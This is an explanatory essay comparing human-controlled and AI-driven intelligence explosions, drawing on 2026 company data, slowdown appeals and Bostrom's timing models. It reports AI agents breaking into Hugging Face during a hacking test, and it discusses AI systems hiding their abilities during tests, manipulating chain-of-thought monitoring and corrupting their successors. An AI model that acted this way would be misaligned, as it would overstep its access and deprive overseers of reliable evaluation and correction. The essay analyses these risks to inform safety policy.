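# Is an intelligence explosion under human control safer than a fast one driven by AI?

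## What the two paths are

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI systems, and years of advances arrive within months or less. Each AI system helps to build a better one, which is more help in building the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. For most of its history the idea was speculation, but in 2026 the companies that build the most capable systems began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also urged a slower pace.

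People who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about which kind would be less dangerous. On a human-controlled path, people decide each major step, can follow what is happening and can stop it. On an AI-driven path, AI systems do and direct most of the work, faster than people can review it. Whether the human-controlled path is safer, as its definition suggests, depends in part on what "control" means, because the word covers several things and people can have some of them without the others.

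The loop's name, "recursive self-improvement", has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it only for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI systems doing all of it. Ord's definition suits a comparison of the two paths better, because Anthropic's leaves hardly any development work for people to direct.

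### Good's machine and its proviso

The mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

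A widely quoted version came a few years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the intelligence explosion that followed would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord points out that Good left one step unstated, which is that each new machine must also be able to design a better one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

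Gizmodo noted that quotations of the passage almost always omit that condition, along with the opening sentence of Good's paper, which claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) ends its quotation just before the condition, and Ord ends his a sentence earlier.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use, so his explosion is AI-driven in the terms above. His proviso makes safety depend on the first machine doing as people ask and teaching them how to control it, rather than on people directing the process. This looks circular, because advice on control is only worth having from a machine that is already docile. A machine that far surpasses its makers could presumably give bad advice that they would find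 convincing.

The contrast between a controlled explosion and an uncontrolled one is older than the current argument among AI companies. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit. They ended with recommendations for making a controlled explosion more likely. Their third claim distinguishes the two kinds of explosion only by whether they are controlled, not by their speed or by who does the research.

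### What "human control" can mean

In one sense, people have control when they decide what the research should aim at, which systems to train, and whether to release them. A company's board could vote on every new model but rely on a two-page summary of forty thousand experiments, written by an AI system that left out failures it was told to report. The board would make every decision, but it would understand very little, and the system would not be obeying it.

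In another sense, people have control when they have time to read, test and understand each step before the next one comes. For example, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) might run a laboratory by themselves and publish each planned change two months ahead. Outside scientists would study and understand every plan, but they would have no vote, and the agents would carry on whatever anyone replied.

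Finally, control can mean that AI systems do what people tell them. This is close to the technical term alignment, which means that a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Suppose a developer gives a system a single instruction, to build the best possible successor and keep going, and then leaves on holiday. Twenty generations later, every system has followed the instruction, but no person has made a decision since the first day, and nobody could explain how the newest system works.

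That last case is less stable than it looks. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain observes that people may also ask each new system to refine the definition of "better". If they do, systems a few generations later could be quite different from the first ones.

The examples are invented, but real cases can also meet one sense of control without meeting another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on tasks set by the company's staff, as part of a test of hacking skills, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Policy tools also aim at different senses. Ord lists "retaining meaningful human control" as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement and a monthly speed limit on capability gains as another. A speed limit gives people time to follow what is happening, but it doesn't give them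 a vote or make AI systems more obedient.

Still, losing control in one sense makes it harder to keep in the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. People in that position may keep the formal right to decide long after their decisions have stopped having much effect.

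Whether people control the explosion is a separate question from which people control it. A perfectly obedient system might obey only one head of government, who sets every goal and has the time and staff to understand each step. The explosion would then be under human control in all the senses above, even though nobody else had any control over it. Chan and colleagues treat the loss of human control over AI and the erosion of checks on power as two distinct risks. At the extreme, the first leads to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society against people's wishes, and the second leads to a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to do the same. Anthropic also includes authoritarian surveillance of whole populations among the possible harms in its scenario where people still set the direction of research.

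### Three feedback loops

How much time people have also depends on what the AI systems are improving. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and other code, which then produce better AI systems on existing chips. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months, though refining an already trained model takes much less. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can make better chips. Bringing a new technology into the factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories,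 and a new factory takes years. They expect automation to come in that order. Software comes first because the work is wholly virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and chip production has to wait for advanced robots. They call an explosion driven by the software loop alone a software intelligence explosion, one that also needs the chip technology loop an AI-technology explosion, and one that needs all three a full-stack intelligence explosion.

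Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. It matters for control because it is how long people have to examine one system before its successor exists. The software loop has the shortest generation time, which is why most of the worry about runaway speed concerns software. Chan and colleagues focus on that loop partly because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately.

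### Four combinations

Speed and direction are independent, at least on paper. If "fast" means faster than people can review, there are four possible explosions.

| | Slow enough for people to review | Too fast for people to review |
|---|---|---|
| **People direct the work** | The human-controlled path: people study each step and then decide on the next | People choose the goals and approve releases, but check only a sample of what the AI systems do |
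| **AI systems direct the work** | AI systems set their own research aims, while scarce chips or slow factory building hold the pace down | The AI-driven path: AI systems choose, run and judge the research, and people learn the results afterwards |

The debate usually compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, for example, argues for expecting the slow, human-directed case. It separates intelligence, a person's own cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using tools and technology. Human techne has grown greatly over history while human intelligence has not, and techne also differs more from person to person. Machines would therefore overtake people in techne over a prolonged period, and human organisations could keep them under control.

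The other two cases get less attention, although one of them may be the closest to happening. In this fast, human-directed case, AI development is largely automated, but people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading toward this future, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People would be in charge, but each of them would be directing far more work than anyone could read. In the slow, AI-directed case, AI systems build their own successors, and Anthropic supposes that the available computing power will then largely set the pace. If computing power grew slowly, people might have plenty of time to watch a process that they no longer ran.

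"Slow" is relative here. Chan and colleagues require an explosion to compress years of advances into months or less, while Davidson and colleagues set no threshold because they consider any exact one fairly arbitrary. Five years of progress in ten months would be an explosion even by the stricter standard, and people would have ten months to keep up with it.

Comparing only two corners of the table can mislead, because an argument for one path may be about only one of the two properties. Someone who worries only about speed should be fairly content with AI systems that direct their own research under an enforced speed limit, but someone who fears that misaligned AI systems will choose the goals would think the limit mostly delays the problem.

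### Where things stand in late 2026

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results, which use a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI system does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Chan and colleagues put the starting point at 1% in March). Claude collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area where Claude works at AL5, which would mean spotting a problem, working out a solution, and building, testing and deploying it without human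 involvement.

"Leads" therefore means less than it might seem to, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises. People direct an AL4 task in the sense that matters for the table above.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can complete a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below total human working time, but by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it does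 not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Both companies say people keep much the same role. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Engineers there now give Claude the goal of a task without having to specify the method, but Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals.

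That weakness may not last, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the person had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. This sample favors the models because the person's choices had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

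All these figures come from companies measuring themselves, so they are uncertain. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. AI can also do a large share of the work without driving an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level that would trigger one. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported that in October Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet.

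The companies say that people still make the large decisions, but it is already harder for people to follow the work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and Mint reports that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

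## The case for a slower explosion with people in charge

Some of the people who run this research want it to slow down. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow it, and in September the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic each published an essay calling for a slower pace. They expect AI to keep helping build better AI, but they want people to keep making the important decisions and to have enough time to make them well.

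### Why more time might help

A slower explosion gives developers more time to find and fix the unintended flaws that new AI systems usually have. Suppose they need four months to find and fix a serious flaw. If a new generation arrives every six months, they can fix it before the system helps to build its successor. If a new generation arrives every two weeks, about eight more will exist by the time they fix it, and all of them may have inherited the flaw.

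Society learns from mistakes too, as long as they are small enough to recover from. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would make the jumps in capability between releases larger, so people would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the July break-in at Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. It hurt nobody and did little damage, but he thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. If progress had been fast enough, those more capable agents might have been the first to misbehave.

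More time is only useful if the work that reduces risk can catch up with the work that creates it. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond. His claim is more convincing for deliberation and public understanding than for safety research. Better software can't make a parliament debate ten times faster, but AI systems could presumably speed up safety research as well.

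The flaws discussed so far are accidental, but Ord also raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. A system that writes the training code, produces the training data and grades its successor's answers would have many chances to pass on its own aims. If people review the code and an unrelated system does some of the grading, the AI would have to get its changes past both in every generation.

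Speed also affects how far apart competitors are. If a company is six months ahead of its rival, and its AI systems make its research ten times faster before the rival's can do the same, its lead becomes worth five years of progress at the old rate. Ord says that this wider gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Amodei, however, wants to slow down without giving up the United States' lead over China. A narrow gap appeals to people worried about one company dominating the world, but not to those who think the company or country in second place would be worse than the leader.

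Finally, a slower explosion gives the public time to object. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more public deliberation. A legislature that hears about a dangerous system in March may not pass a law until the following year. By then a fast explosion could be over, or the systems the law describes could be out of date.

A slower pace would help with most of this even if AI systems were directing the work, but it wouldn't do much to stop a flawed system from shaping its successors. To prevent that, people have to look at what the system is doing and be able to overrule it. Time for public debate is also of little use if nobody has the power to act on the result.

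Besides meaningful human control and monthly speed limits, Ord suggests careful monitoring, enforced pauses when systems reach certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement. A pause gives people time, and a ban could keep a particular decision in human hands, for instance by forbidding an AI system to approve its own successor's training data. Governments could impose these restrictions by law, or companies could adopt them as industry practice or internal policy. Ord doesn't say which he prefers. He gives his reasons briefly before turning to the mathematics of growth, and says only that they "could provide strong reasons" against pursuing recursive self-improvement.

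### An older argument about gradual progress

The idea that slower progress leaves time to learn comes from a long-running argument about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that it would arrive gradually. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the change to be sudden and probably fatal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their debate.

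Christiano predicted that the world economy, which doubles in size roughly every 25 years, would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version earlier. He argued that, for the same reason, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

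If he was right, people would notice that something enormous was happening before it became catastrophic. They could test systems slightly below human level and bring in governments. In a sudden takeoff, by contrast, researchers would have to prepare all their safety methods in advance, without any trial and error on the kind of system that mattered.

Yudkowsky replied that a smooth curve might not look smooth to the people living through it. An AI system that expected people to switch it off if they knew its abilities could pretend to be weaker until it no longer needed to. This also weakens the present case for going slowly, because four months of testing are worth much less if the system knows it is being tested and behaves well until the testing ends. But a longer test still gives researchers more chances to catch the deception, so Yudkowsky's reply is more a reason to improve the tests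 than to hurry.

Gradual progress also has a drawback, according to Astral Codex Ten. In a sudden takeoff, whoever had the first powerful system would control the process and, if they were wise, could do everything properly. In a gradual one, the outcome would depend on the usual muddle of economic and political competition, in which more people could influence events but nobody would be in charge.

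Christiano was making a forecast, not asking anyone to slow down, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. People who now call for a slower pace mostly agree with him about the benefits of gradual progress but no longer expect it to happen without effort.

### People and AI doing research together

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, are more concerned with who does the research than with how fast it goes. They work at FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta. They object to pursuing self-improving AI because the goal is to remove people from the research as quickly as possible. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI systems to do AI research with people.

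AI systems became good at coding partly because developers put a lot of effort into that skill in particular, and Weston and Foerster think collaboration needs similar effort. Developers would first create benchmarks that measure how well a system works with a human researcher, and then find training data and methods that raise the scores.

The skills would cover the whole research process. A person and an AI system would pick a problem together, agree on how to measure success, suggest ideas, plan and run experiments, and work out what went wrong. They would also work together on safety methods and on the values that future systems should have. Groups of people could use the same systems to debate a problem and look for consensus. Weston and Foerster want this collaboration to improve the quality of research, and they contrast it with fully automated systems that mainly produce papers faster.

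Weston and Foerster expect people and AI systems working together to find the next breakthrough sooner than self-improving AI could alone, since people and AI are currently good at different things. They base this on how past breakthroughs happened. Important advances have often combined new data with a new method, as when researchers built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and then AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. Such advances took people years and many dead ends.

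Supporters of a slower explosion think it would be safer because people could steer the research at each step and would understand more of it. An AI system working alone might pursue the wrong goal, since an instruction to "solve AI" leaves out what people need. Even advocates of AI that learns by itself from experience admit that this way of learning gives people fewer opportunities to intervene. Supporters of the slower approach also want researchers to publish reproducible results where possible, so that outsiders can check them.

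*AI & Human Co-Improvement* is a position paper and doesn't test a joint team against an AI system working alone. Its claim about speed also depends on AI not yet being mature enough to improve itself fully, and AI has become much better at research since December 2025. Still, Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with its researchers' own choices fits the claim quite well, since each was better at different moments. It is hard to tell which suggestion is better, but a team that could would do better than either member alone.

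Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that co-improvement can last. In *Import AI 437*, he calls it a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He asks whether researchers who see automated AI research coming are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers "Perhaps". He doesn't explain why, but competition is an obvious reason to share his doubt. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Once AI systems do better research without human colleagues than with them, a company that keeps people involved for safety will progress more slowly than one that doesn't.

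### What the 2026 appeals ask for

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was a response to that competitive pressure. It notes that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

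The letter asks for "the option to buy time". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet or say how much time to gain. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees had signed by the following day. He thinks the modest request helped, because people could sign without agreeing that it was already time to slow down.

The signatories didn't agree on much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies take a sudden acceleration seriously,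 but weaker evidence that a slower explosion would be safe.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded that they supported being able to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said slower development might be necessary to give society time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

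OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the letter, went further in September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he now expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*).

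Part of his reason is that developers build an AI system by repeating a simple training step an enormous number of times, rather than designing it piece by piece. He concludes that people can't assume the result follows human principles, or applies them to new situations as a person would, according to The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*. Monitoring is also getting harder. Researchers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* reports that more advanced systems could learn to reason about these checks and manipulate what they reveal. This makes Yudkowsky's old worry about systems that hide their abilities a practical problem for anyone who hopes to learn from tests.

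Pachocki says that OpenAI will, on its own, hold back further scaling when necessary. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. His slowdown would therefore last until those standards exist, so it couldn't run out before the work is finished, as a fixed period could. But companies in a hurry could agree on weak standards.

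Pachocki also writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics, but gives this less priority because it sees more urgency in recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on the alignment problem. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that shares the title of Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI isn't trying to steer away from recursive self-improvement. He would prefer AI that was worse at it and better at mathematics or medicine. Safety and capabilities research need similar skills, so a company that builds an automated safety researcher may also get an automated capabilities researcher.

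Amodei's essay gives the most specific timeframe. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. As reasons for slowing down, he cites the Hugging Face incident and says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation.

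He proposes that companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train new models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the time to reduce operational mistakes, test models for longer, and make progress on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

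Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. If he is right, a year of delay is most useful when systems are capable enough to show dangerous behaviour but too weak to do irreparable damage. Christiano hoped gradual progress would provide a similar period without a deliberate delay.

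In November, Amodei (2026) followed with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states mustn't build it first. He says people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

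Lifland (2026) disagrees about how long this would take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, he writes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed.

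The two positions are closer than they look, since a year or two could greatly reduce the risk and still leave far too much. They differ on how hard alignment is. Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping. Amodei is more hopeful, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

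### The companies' own interests

Many people making this case work for companies that would have to follow the resulting rules, and might benefit from them. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI announced how much work its research agents were doing. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says some readers took it for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". He also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies".

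A slowdown could suit the leading companies. If every company slows down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front and can spend less on staying there. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture (getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company).

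But the case for more time to correct mistakes doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI being sincere, since a company can benefit from a rule that is also a good idea. Ord, who works at Oxford University, gives several of the same reasons for worrying about speed. Lifland wants much stricter measures than the companies have offered.

The companies' interests matter more for details such as how long a slowdown should last, which research it should cover and who checks compliance. Amodei's preference for pacing over pausing suits a company that sells AI, so his reasons for it deserve more scrutiny than his reasons for worrying. His offer to let in outside evaluators deserves less suspicion, because it would let other people test what Anthropic says about itself, and Anthropic committed to it before its competitors did.

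### A stage before full automation

The other objection is that people working with AI may be a temporary arrangement that leads to the AI-driven path anyway. Weston and Foerster largely concede this. They expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, just as in the approach they reject. They say the difference is that people would have had more opportunities to guide the process.

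Co-improvement could even bring full automation sooner. To train a good research partner, developers would collect examples of people choosing problems, rejecting bad ideas and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. AI systems still lack these skills, and a system that learned them well enough to be an excellent research partner might soon be able to do the research without people.

Weston and Foerster could reply that the stage is worth having even if it ends. If people spend it finding out how to align AI, the system that eventually improves itself should be safer than one that nobody had guided. This is reasonable, but it changes the aim of co-improvement. Weston and Foerster also describe a future in which people are always a necessary part of scientific and economic decisions, and a few years of guidance don't secure that. Once a system can do the research alone, people will remain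 necessary only if a law or an agreement requires their involvement.

Calls for a slower pace have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz reads Pachocki as ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. On that reading, people would slow down to hand over some of the most important work more safely. They would still have to judge whether the automated researchers' results were correct, and a convincing but wrong result could do more harm than no result.

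Amodei's speed limit is meant to stop the last part of the handover by banning full recursive self-improvement by law, even at companies whose systems are capable of it. The limit would have to hold when breaking it was most profitable and when its enforcers probably understood the systems less well than ever.

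## The case that a fast AI-driven path is no worse

Some people who take the dangers seriously doubt that slowing down, or keeping people in charge, would make things better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the people who would die during a delay. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, thinks somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, so careful people should work on it. Tom Davidson suspects that a person who used AI to seize the world would rule it worse than an AI that seized it. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the other two are wrong.

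### What a year of delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

Those deaths add up to about 62 million a year. Suppose a developer could launch superintelligence now or spend another year on safety, and that a successful launch would end these deaths immediately. If the developer waited, 62 million people would die in that year. A failed launch would kill all 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point off the chance of failure saves 82 million lives on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

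By the same arithmetic, two extra years, the most that Amodei mentions, would have to lower the risk by about one and a half percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe they would, but someone who puts it at 1% should reject the extra time, because even perfect safety research couldn't lower the risk by more than one point.

Bostrom's own models count years of life. In the simplest one, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

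(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. A more realistic one lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so that a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

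| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if research progresses slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate and the risk is high.

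If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. After a year's wait, the chance of success is 82%, but one person in 40 has died, so the average is about 1,119.7 years plus the year spent waiting. The two choices are almost equal, and the best wait is about eight months.

This result is much less favourable to delay than the rough calculation above, in which a two-point reduction would save 164 million lives and lose 62 million. The difference comes from Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are far from old age. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real number of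 deaths, his other assumptions would favour waiting several years.

The best wait also depends on other assumptions. In this example, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero.

### When to wait, and for whom

Bostrom's practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly towards AI that can do everything people can and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. At that point researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use its abilities in their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, perhaps a year of fast progress after that, and then diminishing returns.

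Developers would probably miss that opportunity on an AI-driven path because the system's successors would arrive too soon. Bostrom's argument is about speed and gives no reason to let AI systems direct the work.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) disagrees with Bostrom about when a pause is most useful. In its main case, a month's pause at the start of the period of rapid progress reduces the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time, by 0.117. The benefit more than doubles if developers use the month to move computing power from capabilities to safety research. But the benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is already dangerous to have around, and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to prevent. Bostrom could still be right if stronger models make safety research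 much more productive.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers could continue their work in secret, or move it into military projects with less oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Governments could build powerful systems to enforce the pause and then use them for other purposes, or a short moratorium could become permanent. For reasons like these, he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

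All of Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly that this leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. Extinction would prevent all later lives as well as ending the present ones. Bostrom himself found in a 2003 paper on technological delay that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. In replies to readers of the new paper, he says he doesn't endorse its narrow viewpoint all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight in a more complicated view.

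Earlier estimates were more cautious. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is worrying if a few of them make the decision.

Häggström also thinks that most people don't want the bargain. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a step. Bostrom's analysis makes the question of consent harder to avoid, because he finds that the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 and ill has little to lose from an early launch,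 while a healthy child has time to wait for better odds.

Delay would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence, because much of the harm that Bostrom attributes to delay comes from having no other way to stop ageing. He considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then harm existing people less than waiting ten years would now. AI systems well short of superintelligence might help develop such treatments, although clinical trials would still take years.

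### Someone will do it anyway

Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost many nights' sleep over the dangers. He believes the benefits are likely to outweigh them, pointing to children dying of leukaemia and parents with Alzheimer's disease. This is a judgement rather than a calculation like Bostrom's, because Clune doesn't estimate the risks or the benefits.

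His other main reason is that he considers self-improving AI inevitable. If people who care about safety refuse to work on it, others will build it without them. He respects people who stay away but feels obliged to make the technology as safe as he can.

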